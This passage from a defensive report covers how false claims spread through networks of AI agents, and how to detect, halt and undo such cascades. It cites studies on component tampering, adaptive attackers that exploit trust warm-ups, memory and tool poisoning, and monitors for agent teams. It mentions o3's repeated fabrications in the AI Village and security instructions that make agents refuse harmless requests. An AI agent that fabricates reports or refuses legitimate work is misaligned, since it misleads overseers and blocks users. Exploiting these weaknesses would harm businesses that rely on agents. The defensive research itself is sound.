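| Signed tool | The publisher released this version and nobody has changed it | Whether the tool is safe and its output accurate |
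| Agent identity | The request came from a particular agent with a known owner | Whether something the agent read had manipulated it |

The best-known format for content provenance records is C2PA, an open standard whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Some websites remove the records when people upload files, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

Signing a tool would stop an attacker from swapping in a different program between the publisher and the user. It wouldn't help if the volunteers who maintain a popular tool accepted a malicious update, because they would sign that update like any other.

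Agent identity is the least developed of the four. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. A company can give each of its agents a separate credential, but without a shared standard, other companies may have no reliable way to check those credentials.

None of these methods establishes that a claim is true. The Associated Press hoax came from a genuine account, so it would have passed a check of the account. A signature gives extra protection against hijacking only if the key is harder to steal than the account's password. Signatures also make an attack easier to trace, because a defender who discovers one false notice can find and block everything else signed with the same key.

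### When a correct answer leads to the wrong decision

An answer can be authentic and correct and still mislead the system that uses it. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Jev, a commercial AI model that gives other software short answers such as yes or no. In one example, the software decides whether an operator's credentials allow them to use a machine. One component extracts the facts from the operator's record, a second writes the question for Jev, and a third passes Jev's answer to the code that makes the decision. The researchers changed the output of one component at a time, without modifying Jev.

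| What they changed | How | Wrong approvals | Check that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Moved an expiry date up to five days later | 6 of 6 | Compare the facts with the original record |
| The question | Asked whether to refuse permission, although the code treated "yes" as approval | 11 of 12 | Confirm that "yes" means approval |
| The answer | Reused a correct answer from before the record changed | 12 of 12 | Match the answer to the current request |

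More obvious checks missed these changes. The altered expiry date was still a valid date, so a format check would have accepted it. A check that compared the reversed question with the policy let all 11 wrong approvals through, because the question still mentioned the right conditions. A check that the reused answers came from Jev let all 12 through. An auditor who saw only the old question and answer also accepted them, because neither showed that the record had changed since.

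The successful checks had little downside, except that comparing extractions with the original record wrongly rejected 3 of 36 accurate ones. The results show that checking where an answer came from is not enough. They don't establish how common such attacks are, because Dong and colleagues invented all the cases, chose ones in which a small change would reverse the decision, and assumed that the attacker already controlled a component.

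The same problem can arise without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents request data about one machine or period and receive data about a similar one. The program continued as if it had received the requested data, because the planning model that wrote it had not accounted for the substitution.

In each of these failures, a system kept an answer without the conditions that made it correct. Jev's "yes" was right for one question about one version of the record, but the code kept only the "yes". Evidence should therefore stay attached to its question, time and purpose, and the receiving system should check all three against the decision it is about to make.

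Binding a score to its time could keep Harrow from losing an order. Suppose the notice site removes the false notice after one day, before Harrow has paid anyone late. The ratings firm's new score is 17, but the pump maker's agent has saved the previous day's score of 41. That score has a valid signature, so it passes an authenticity check and the agent drops Harrow. If the score came with an expiry time and a list of its inputs, the agent could discover that one input had changed and request a new score.

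The question and purpose behind the score matter more to the lender. If the ratings firm designed the score to predict missed deliveries over the next month, it may be a poor guide to whether Harrow will repay a loan. Binding the score to its question and purpose would let the lender's software reject it for credit decisions.

The signature has to cover these details as well as the score, because otherwise an attacker could attach an old score to a new date. The ratings firm must also choose how long a score remains valid. A short period limits the damage from outdated scores, but a brief outage at the firm could then leave every customer without a usable score.

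## Cross-checking claims when sources are not independent

A valid signature and a recent date can show that Harrow's risk score is genuine and current, but not that the notice it is based on is true. To guard against a false notice, the pump maker could buy scores from five ratings firms and drop a supplier only if at least three of them score it above the cut-off. How much this helps depends on where the five firms get their information.

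### Five firms and one news summariser

Suppose each firm misjudges 10% of suppliers and the firms' errors are independent. The majority is then wrong only when three, four or five firms err at once, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Now suppose all five firms use the same news summariser, and there is a 5% chance that someone has fed it a false claim that makes all five wrong about a supplier. The probability of a wrong majority rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Adding firms reduces the effect of their separate errors but not of the shared one:

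| Number of firms | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared summariser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Unanimous agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose a buyer initially thinks a supplier is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If five independent firms all call it unsafe, the odds that they are right are about 59,000 to 1. With the shared summariser, the odds are only about 11 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 for a single firm.

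The 5% is invented, and a defender will rarely know the true figure. But even a 1% chance of a shared failure would double the error rate of the five-firm majority to 1.8%.

A source that repeats another's claim adds evidence only if it would have noticed a mistake and refused to pass it on. In 2025, CNBC and Reuters repeated a false headline about tariffs without catching the error, so their reports added little evidence beyond the posts on X.

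### Different language models, same mistakes

Five firms with five separate news suppliers could still fail together if their language models misread the news in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

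Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap. Still, a supplier like Harrow could lose every customer at once if the customers' models all misread the same notice.

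Choosing a second model from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break the problem into two parts. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Replacing the second model with one from another family that also accepts 20% might lower ρ to 0.26, which would reduce that share to 8.2%. Replacing it with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce the share to 6.3%, even if ρ stayed at 0.36.

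Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average values of ρ for same-family and mixed-family pairs among 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered the shared rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A company choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before its developer, although results from Kim and colleagues suggest that higher correlation will cancel part of the gain.

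Comparing models in pairs can also miss failures that affect all of them. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never, rather than the eighth of the time expected if all three were independent.

Chen (2026) counted these joint failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A vote can only select an answer that at least one model gave, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. An estimate based on pairwise correlations had predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

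These studies measured ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. An attacker who can test false claims on several models could look for one that fools them all before publishing it, so the rates may understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

### How much a panel of AI judges adds

Developers often ask several language models to judge a piece of work and accept the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth as

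k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a company needs some questions with known answers to identify the best judge. Using only one judge per family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method, which helped on one task and hurt on another.

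Some questions were ambiguous, so a verdict counted as "wrong" might only have differed from most people's on a close call. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and every task asked them to choose from a short list of answers, so the figure could differ for a panel that reviews long reports.

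A company can find some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements both models accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

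The check can't detect consistent errors. Two models that have read the false notice may both accept that Harrow has a safety fault and reject the statement that it has none. They would give the same answers if the fault were real.

### Reaching agreement when some parties lie

In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how honest parties can reach the same decision when others may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. Without signed messages, n parties can tolerate f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so tolerating one liar takes at least four parties and tolerating two takes at least seven.

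Three parties can't reliably cross-check claims if even one of them may be lying. Suppose a ratings firm tells the pump maker that Harrow is safe, but the lender says the firm told it the opposite. Either the firm gave two different answers or the lender is lying, and the pump maker can't tell which.

Adding an insurer solves the problem if all three customers tell one another what the firm told them. If the firm lies, the customers all end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same majority. If one customer lies, the other two each have two honest reports against one false one.

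Signatures remove the ambiguity because nobody can change the firm's signed answer while passing it on, and two conflicting signed answers prove that the firm lied. Honest parties can then agree no matter how many others lie.

These results assume that the participants are known, that each recipient knows who sent a message, and that messages arrive within a known time. They also require a limit on the number of liars, which is hard to guarantee in an open environment where one attacker can register many accounts. Shared components can also break this limit. Seven agents can tolerate two liars, but if three of them use the same poisoned language model, a single attack produces three liars.

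Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. The method ensures that honest parties reach the same decision and that they use an honest sender's message as sent. If an honest ratings firm believes a false notice, the method can work as designed and all the firm's customers will still agree on a wrong score.

### Discarding extreme values

When the reports are numbers, a system can limit a liar's influence by discarding the extremes. To tolerate f liars among at least 2f + 1 sources, it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. The result always lies within the range of the honest values. For example, if four honest firms score Harrow at 15, 17, 18 and 20 and an attacker's firm reports 90, the ordinary average is 32. Without the 15 and the 90, the average is 18.3.

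An attacker can still tip a close decision. Suppose the honest scores are 28, 32, 35 and 39, which average 33.5. If the attacker adds a fifth score of 39 or more, the trimmed average rises to 35.3, just above the pump maker's cut-off of 35. A score of 39 would not look suspicious, because an honest firm gave the same one.

The method is even harder to apply to written claims because they have no highest or lowest value. A fluent report that Harrow may suspend deliveries does not stand out in style or content, since real suppliers sometimes do suspend deliveries. If the report that differs most from the rest comes from the only inspector who visited the foundry, it may even be the accurate one, and a rule that discarded it for being different would throw away the best evidence.

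*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) adapts the idea to text. Its software converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then selects the answer most similar to a large enough group of the others. This method resisted every attack tested, including those designed to defeat it, whereas attacks on existing ways of combining answers succeeded up to 100% of the time.

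The method relies on most agents being honest and on honest agents giving similar answers. Both conditions still hold if several honest agents have read the same false notice, but the software would then select their shared mistake.

### Setting trust weights with known answers

Abedini and colleagues instead give less influence to agents that perform badly. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, lowering an attacker's trust weight reduces its influence on the other agents, but the model doesn't include a way to identify the attacker. The researchers therefore test each agent on questions with known answers.

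In the warm-up version of the defence, each agent answers ten such questions before starting the task. Its trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The system then shows these weights beside the agents' messages and tells every agent to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority.

The spot-check version has no warm-up. Every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner updates the weights after a random 20% of the real questions, using the answers agents gave before any discussion. A combined version uses both methods.

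The attack success rate in the table is the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then promotes wrong answers.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Spot checks | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
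| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The warm-up cut a simple attacker's average success rate by about two-thirds. Against an adaptive attacker, it was much worse than no defence, because it directed honest agents to follow the attacker. GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant model without a defence, but 95% of its honest agents switched when the warm-up was used against the adaptive attacker.

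Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates eventually detect an attacker who behaves well at first, but this is true only of some models. With the combined defence, three of the five models still did worse than with no defence, and the average was back at 0.22. The test was deliberately harsh, since the attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended. The researchers did not report how spot checks alone performed against an adaptive attacker, which would be useful to know because spot checks have no warm-up to exploit.

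The defence also needs known answers. Quiz questions have them, but nobody knows in advance whether a supplier will deliver next month. Reid and colleagues point out that in law, only a qualified practitioner can check an agent's output, and that long-term plans have no known right answer. A ratings firm could test its news summariser on old notices whose outcomes are now clear. However, an attacker who reports accurately on every supplier except Harrow would pass that test and keep a high trust weight.

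Someone has to hold the answers and set the weights. One organisation can do this if it runs every agent, but the pump maker can't set the weights inside a ratings firm. The scorer also becomes a target, and in Jamshidi's experiments the attack on the judge did the most damage. The weights are also based on accuracy, not independence, so five copies of one good source would all receive high weights and could all fail together.

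### Adding agents or making them more stubborn

Adding honest agents doesn't require known answers, but each one costs money to run, and they do little against an attacker at the hub of a star layout.

Making agents more stubborn helps against a hub attacker. An owner can do this by telling agents to keep to their original task, rely on a verified database or examine a peer's claim before accepting it. In the earlier example, a persistent attacker eventually moved an agent with stubbornness γ = 1/4 halfway to a false belief. If γ were 1/2, the attacker would move it only a quarter of the way.

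The same agent would also move only a quarter of the way if it started out wrong and a peer kept giving it the right answer. Stubborn groups have more trouble reaching agreement, and a stubborn agent with poor judgment can pull the others in the wrong direction.

Abedini and colleagues varied the instructions given to the honest agents. Telling the agents to argue more persuasively improved results most consistently, and telling them to be both persuasive and stubborn generally worked best. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, barely benefited, perhaps because it could not keep to the assigned character.

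A company that runs all its agents and has many past cases with known outcomes can use trust weights if it keeps testing at unpredictable times. Without known outcomes, moderate stubbornness is the cheaper option. Adding agents is worth the money mainly when they bring new information and no single agent controls the discussion.

### What resistance costs in cooperation

Agents that guard against attackers may also reject honest agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre, 2025) describes a potential trade-off between a multi-agent system's security and how efficiently its agents collaborate.

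Even a small rise in the refusal rate can block many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 100 is malicious, and safety instructions make an agent refuse an extra 10% of the harmless ones. The agent then turns away about ten more harmless requests for each malicious one that arrives. That could be acceptable for protecting a bank transfer, but it would slow down an ordinary purchasing team.

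Newer research suggests that the amount of performance lost to security depends on a system's design. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, 2026) tested 13 ways of arranging agents' roles, connections and memory. Attack success rates varied by up to 3.8 times among designs with similar or better performance on ordinary tasks, so a company may be able to gain security without losing performance. But no design was best everywhere. According to a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, the safest layout in one environment was the riskiest in another. A company therefore has to measure both attack success and acceptance of harmless requests on its own system.

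### When to seek another source, a measurement or a person

A defender can apply the following rule to any claim that would change an automated decision:

1. **Count origins.** Trace each source back as far as possible, and count sources with the same origin as one. Treat all sources of unknown origin as a single source.
2. **Seek another source** if it has a different origin and separate errors are still the larger risk. Stop when a shared failure becomes the larger risk.
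3. **Seek a different kind of evidence** once a shared failure is the larger risk, or if the available sources all depend on the same origin or language model. A direct measurement is best if the attacker can't easily change what it measures.
4. **Ask a person** if the measurement contradicts the sources, if no suitable measurement is available in time, or if nobody can undo the action.

In the first table, separate errors account for 9.5 of the 14.5 percentage points with one firm, so a second opinion is worthwhile. With three firms, they account for only 2.7 of the 7.7 points, so the pump maker should stop buying scores and look for something it can measure itself. It could inspect castings from Harrow's last delivery, since the notice can't have altered them.

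A market price or a payment record would be less suitable because an attack can change it. Eisenberg moved the price that Mango's software measured, and the false notice eventually damaged Harrow's payment record.

Suppose the inspection gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the news. If the pump maker acts automatically only when the inspection and the three-firm majority agree, it acts wrongly on about 0.8% of suppliers and refers about 16% to a person. A majority vote of nine ratings firms with a shared summariser would still be wrong on about 5.1% of suppliers.

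Disagreement between language models should not be the only reason to involve a person. In Kohli's main test, sending every disputed item to people would have meant reviewing 681 of 1,000 items and still missing 29 mistakes on which all the models agreed. Irreversible actions therefore need a person's approval even when all the models agree.

The reviewer needs to see the original notice and the age of the account that posted it, and should phone Harrow on a number that didn't come from the notice. If the reviewer sees only the five scores, the decision still depends on the news summariser.

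## Stopping a cascade and undoing its effects

A phone call to Harrow can establish within minutes that there is no safety fault. By then other companies' systems may have acted on the notice, and the pump maker's decision to keep its order won't undo what they did. Stopping the spread takes six steps, and each relies on something the defender prepared earlier.

| Step | What the defender does | What has to exist beforehand |
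|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spots an unusual pattern across several systems | A record of normal behaviour, and someone who receives data from more than one system |
| Slow | Caps or delays automated actions | Limits built into the software, and a tested way to tighten them |
| Isolate | Cuts off the source and every system that has adopted the claim | A map of the connections, and a manual way to do the work meanwhile |
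| Trace | Lists everything that depended on the claim | Logs of inputs and outputs, with their origins |
| Correct | Replaces or reverses each item on the list | A list of recipients, old versions to restore, cancellation periods in contracts |
| Restart | Turns automation back on in stages | Tests for remaining traces of the claim, and low starting limits |

Slowing the spread of a suspect claim comes early in the response because the claim keeps spreading while defenders trace it. They may not yet know whether it is false, so the first measures should be easy to reverse.

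### Patterns that no single system shows

Suppose 40 companies buy from Harrow, and each has a 0.5% chance of dropping it on any given day for its own reasons. The chance that four or more drop it on the same day is about 1 in 20,000. Each buyer sees only its own decision, which looks routine, but someone who could see all 40 decisions would have good reason to investigate.

That person would still get false alarms. Across 10,000 such suppliers, chance alone would produce one false alarm about every two days. A real safety fault would also make many buyers leave at once, so the pattern shows that something has happened but not whether the claim behind it is true.

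A second signal is whether the decisions trace back to several sources or only one. Decisions based on two inspections and a customer's complaint are probably sound, but if they all trace back to one notice from a week-old account, someone should check the notice before buyers move any more orders. The ratings firm could count how many of its scores depend on one new source, but it can't see the orders, and the buyers who can see them often can't see the source.

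Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that companies in a shared environment report incidents to one another and combine their monitoring data. Competitors may not want to share their records, but *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tests a way for separate operators to train a common detector without pooling their records.

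### Detectors for teams of agents

Software can search for suspicious patterns within a single team of AI agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each round of conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as lines. A neural network trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The software then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

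G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in role-playing teams and mostly over 75% in a test of poisoned memory. In a network of 65 agents, it cut the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds from 51% to 12%, although its training data came from teams of eight. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts tested. In a chain, the success rate rose from 21% to 29%.

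*BlindGuard* (2025) objects that this approach needs labelled examples of malicious agents, which defenders rarely have, and instead looks for unusual behaviour without them. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains only on normal traffic, but it checks each message before delivery. It estimates how the message would change its recipient and the rest of the team. If the estimated result is too far from normal, it blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it.

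The average success rate across four kinds of attack was 34.6% with no defence, 20.3% with BlindGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

In one memory-poisoning test, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the malicious messages, and only 1.6% of its alarms were false. A company should expect a far higher share of false alarms because most of its messages are harmless. If three in eight test messages were malicious, the same as the share of attackers in the test teams, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. Where one message in 1,000 is malicious, the same error rates would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable if a false alarm only makes an honest agent rewrite a message, but not if it cuts the agent's connections.

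Shi and colleagues also argue for monitoring the team as a whole. In a pilot with six agents, an attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3.0%, yet the team's combined state changed by 51.8%. The 51.8% depends heavily on how they combined the states. If they had simply placed the six states side by side, the combined state could not have changed by more than 3.0%. The result is a reason to monitor the whole team, but the 51.8% does not measure damage.

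Ordinary mistakes are harder to detect than these designed attacks might suggest. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on errors that teams of agents made without an attacker. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the language model. Errors that started a chain of others were among the hardest to detect. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of failed actions occurred in subtasks that the team still completed correctly, so checking only the results would miss them.

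### What market circuit breakers do

Stock exchanges slow trading with rules that everyone knows in advance. Under US rules dating from 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither pause applies from 3:25 pm, but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

Individual shares have their own price limits. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the limit is 10%. If a share's price stays at either its upper or lower limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

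The Associated Press hoax moved prices by about 1%, too little to trigger the market-wide rule. The limits on single shares would have paused trading in United Airlines long before it fell from $12 to $3. A circuit breaker therefore has to measure something close to the decision it protects. For example, a limit on changes to any one supplier's orders could catch the loss of one small foundry, which a limit on a company's total purchasing would miss.

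### Can a halt make things worse?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem drawn towards the threshold.

The best-known example of a trading halt that seems to have worsened a fall is China's in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. After each pause, investors had a reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of two percentage points would trap them until the next day. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, including worries about the currency, so the rule was not the only cause.

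The US experience was better, as the 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020 and prices never fell as far as the 13% limit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. The gap between thresholds may also matter. The first two US limits are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second only triggers another short pause.

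Separate halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Agents that depend on one another could have the same problem if a circuit breaker stops some of them and the rest keep using old data.

There is less evidence about people triggering halts on purpose. Pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would be extremely expensive. But known limits do attract strategic trading. Ting Chen and colleagues (2019) analyzed account records from the Shenzhen exchange, where most shares could rise by no more than 10% a day. They found that large investors tended to buy a stock on the day it reached the limit and sell it the next day.

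Triggering a company's own breaker could be much easier. If five supplier warnings in an hour freeze all purchasing, an attacker needs only five false notices. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping trigger conditions secret so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy would also weaken the magnet effect, but honest business partners couldn't plan for a halt they didn't know about. A company can also limit what an attacker gains from a halt by choosing what happens during it. If the pump maker's agent keeps its existing suppliers while it waits, an attacker can't use the halt to take Harrow's order away.

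### Limits on what agents can do

Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how often an agent acts, how much it spends in total and how often it calls each tool. They acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult. Records of normal work provide a starting point. If a purchasing agent has never changed more than three suppliers in a day, a limit of five would rarely interfere.

Fifty agents that can each spend $10,000 can together commit $500,000 to the same mistake, so the group needs its own limit in addition to the limit on each agent. The software has to check both limits before every action, not only at the start of a task.

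A delay can be more useful than a cap. If orders become binding only after 15 minutes, staff can cancel them during that time without the supplier's consent. Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between decision and transaction for agents in fast markets.

Sending every blocked action to a person can create a new bottleneck. At three minutes each, 200 decisions would take one reviewer ten hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest inserting known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

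### Isolating more than the source

Cutting off the original attacker leaves the infected agents, those that have already accepted the claim, in place. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with the infected agents. After three rounds, attack success under the attacker-only defence was 11 percentage points higher in a memory attack and 30 points higher in a tool attack.

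Their own defence replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of a trusted agent and uses a language model to correct the infected agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, compared with 13.1% for G-Safeguard. It reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%, compared with 18.0% for G-Safeguard.

These results don't show whether INFA-Guard is better than SAIGuard. Shi and colleagues measured a 39.7% success rate for memory attacks against G-Safeguard, more than twice the figure Zhou and colleagues obtained, so the two sets of tests aren't comparable. INFA-Guard can act only after observing at least one round of conversation, which may be too late if that round includes a payment.

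Isolation can end a cascade even if some transmissions get through. Jamshidi's defence reduced the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. In a large network, each false claim would then reach about five agents on average before dying out, according to the formula for a branching process. In layouts where a few agents had most of the connections, the reproduction number fell from 1.21 to 0.92, which gives an average of about 12 agents. The experiments used only six agents, so both averages are extrapolations.

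The stop signal also has to reach any helpers an agent has launched. Reid and colleagues recommend making each agent shut down its helpers when it stops, and giving every helper a time limit in case the signal fails. An isolated agent's work still has to continue, so staff need a manual procedure and practice using it.

### Tracing the claim in both directions

An investigator can trace a cascade backwards to find its source and forwards to find everything that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues point out that an infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is infected or malicious. The investigator can follow those neighbours back to the attacker. This works only if the map includes every route, including shared files like the one that misled agents in the AI Village.

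The logs need to record what each agent received, what it inferred and what it sent. Reid and colleagues suggest that when several companies are involved, each one sign its part of the record, which commits the company to its account.

Some failures have no single source. If 100 agents all react sensibly to the same price and cause a shortage, an investigator will find that each decision was reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The remedy is then to change the rules or limits, because there is no false claim to recall.

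### Ten minutes to notice, two minutes per hop

Suppose the systems around Harrow update continuously. Someone posts the false notice at minute 0, and the summariser repeats it at minute 2. Each altered output then alters two others after two minutes. Somebody notices at minute 10.

| Minute | New altered outputs | Examples | What undoing them requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | News summary | A withdrawal sent to everyone who received it |
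| 4 | 2 | Two risk scores | New scores, and cancellation of the old ones |
| 6 | 4 | Two orders moved, two credit lines cut | The new suppliers' consent, and action by the lenders |
| 8 | 8 | Competitors' metal purchases, agents' saved notes, an insurer's higher premium | Refunds, edits to memory, a new quotation |
| 10 | 16 | More lenders' decisions, delivery forecasts, records saved for training | Separate action by each owner |

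By then there are 31 altered outputs. If the notice site deletes the notice at minute 10, all 31 remain.

Suppose the deletion does make the summariser issue a correction, which follows the same route as the false claim at the same speed. It reaches the last of the 31 outputs at minute 20. By then, the claim has travelled another five hops and altered 992 more outputs. The correction stays ten minutes behind, so the defender has to stop the claim at the furthest point it has reached or send corrections directly to every system on the trace.

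Freezing the systems four minutes later raises the number of altered outputs to recall from 31 to 127. These figures are based on the number of altered outputs doubling at each hop. If each altered output led to 1.2 others on average, there would be only about seven altered outputs at minute 10.

With a 15-minute holding period on orders, the two orders moved at minute 6 could still be cancelled, and the competitors would have had no reason to buy metal at minute 8.

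Defenders should freeze the actions that are hardest to undo first, and correct errors starting from the source. If the ratings firm recalculates Harrow's score while the false summary is still in its database, it will get 41 again.

### Finding the remaining copies

**Agents' memories** may contain the claim in different words. If each note records its source, the defender can find every note that came from the notice, even those that don't mention it. Deleting those notes is safer than only issuing a correction, which did not convince every agent in tests by Yu and colleagues. Reid and colleagues observe that current tests measure how readily agents adopt a wrong answer, but not how strongly they resist correction afterwards.

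Summaries can distort a correction just as they distorted the notice. A structured message that withdraws the notice by number is safer than a sentence saying that Harrow has no known safety fault, because a program can match the number to its records.

**Scores** need recalculating from corrected inputs, including inputs that the false claim changed indirectly. To bring Harrow's score back to 17, the ratings firm has to exclude both the false notice and the late payments it caused, so it needs a rule for deciding which payments those were.

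**Trained models** are the hardest to correct because the claim isn't stored in one place where someone could delete it. Even a model that wasn't trained on the notice may learn from the pump maker's records that Harrow was a supplier to avoid. If the owner keeps dated copies of its models and training data, it can return to a model from before the attack while it trains a new one without the affected records.

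### Restarting safely

Returning to an earlier software version can be unsafe. The US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software correctly on only seven of its eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. Staff removed the new software from the other seven, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

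The defender should therefore test a copy of the restored system before reconnecting the system itself. For the Harrow notice, the defender might request the firm's score, run a simulated order and search the agents' notes. If the attack involved instructions that copy themselves, the defender needs to clean the agents' files before the agents' next scheduled wake-up, or the instructions can start spreading again.

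Systems near the source should restart first, so that later ones receive corrected data. Each should start with tight limits, and a person should approve any action that can't be undone. If several companies run the systems, they need to agree on the restart order, because one uncorrected system can reintroduce the false claim.

### Who can order a stop

A company that runs every agent can stop them all, provided someone on duty has the authority. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the power to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect.

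When several companies share a platform, their agreement determines who can respond to a cascade. It might let the operator suspend an agent or slow all transactions, and it can set cancellation periods and name an arbitrator. Reid and colleagues advise participants to agree on a joint response to data leaks before one occurs. The same preparation would work for a false claim. Without it, participants will have to negotiate who has authority while the claim spreads.

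In an open environment, each owner can stop only its own systems. The AI Village's operator eventually banned o3 after months of repeated fabrications, but the ban had no effect anywhere else. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that no single operator could halt a failure spreading across platforms. Possible models for a joint response include market circuit breakers, software registries that withdraw bad releases, and emergency teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. Nobody had brought the operators together to combine these approaches, and it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted others' business.

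### Duties in finance and advice for AI agents

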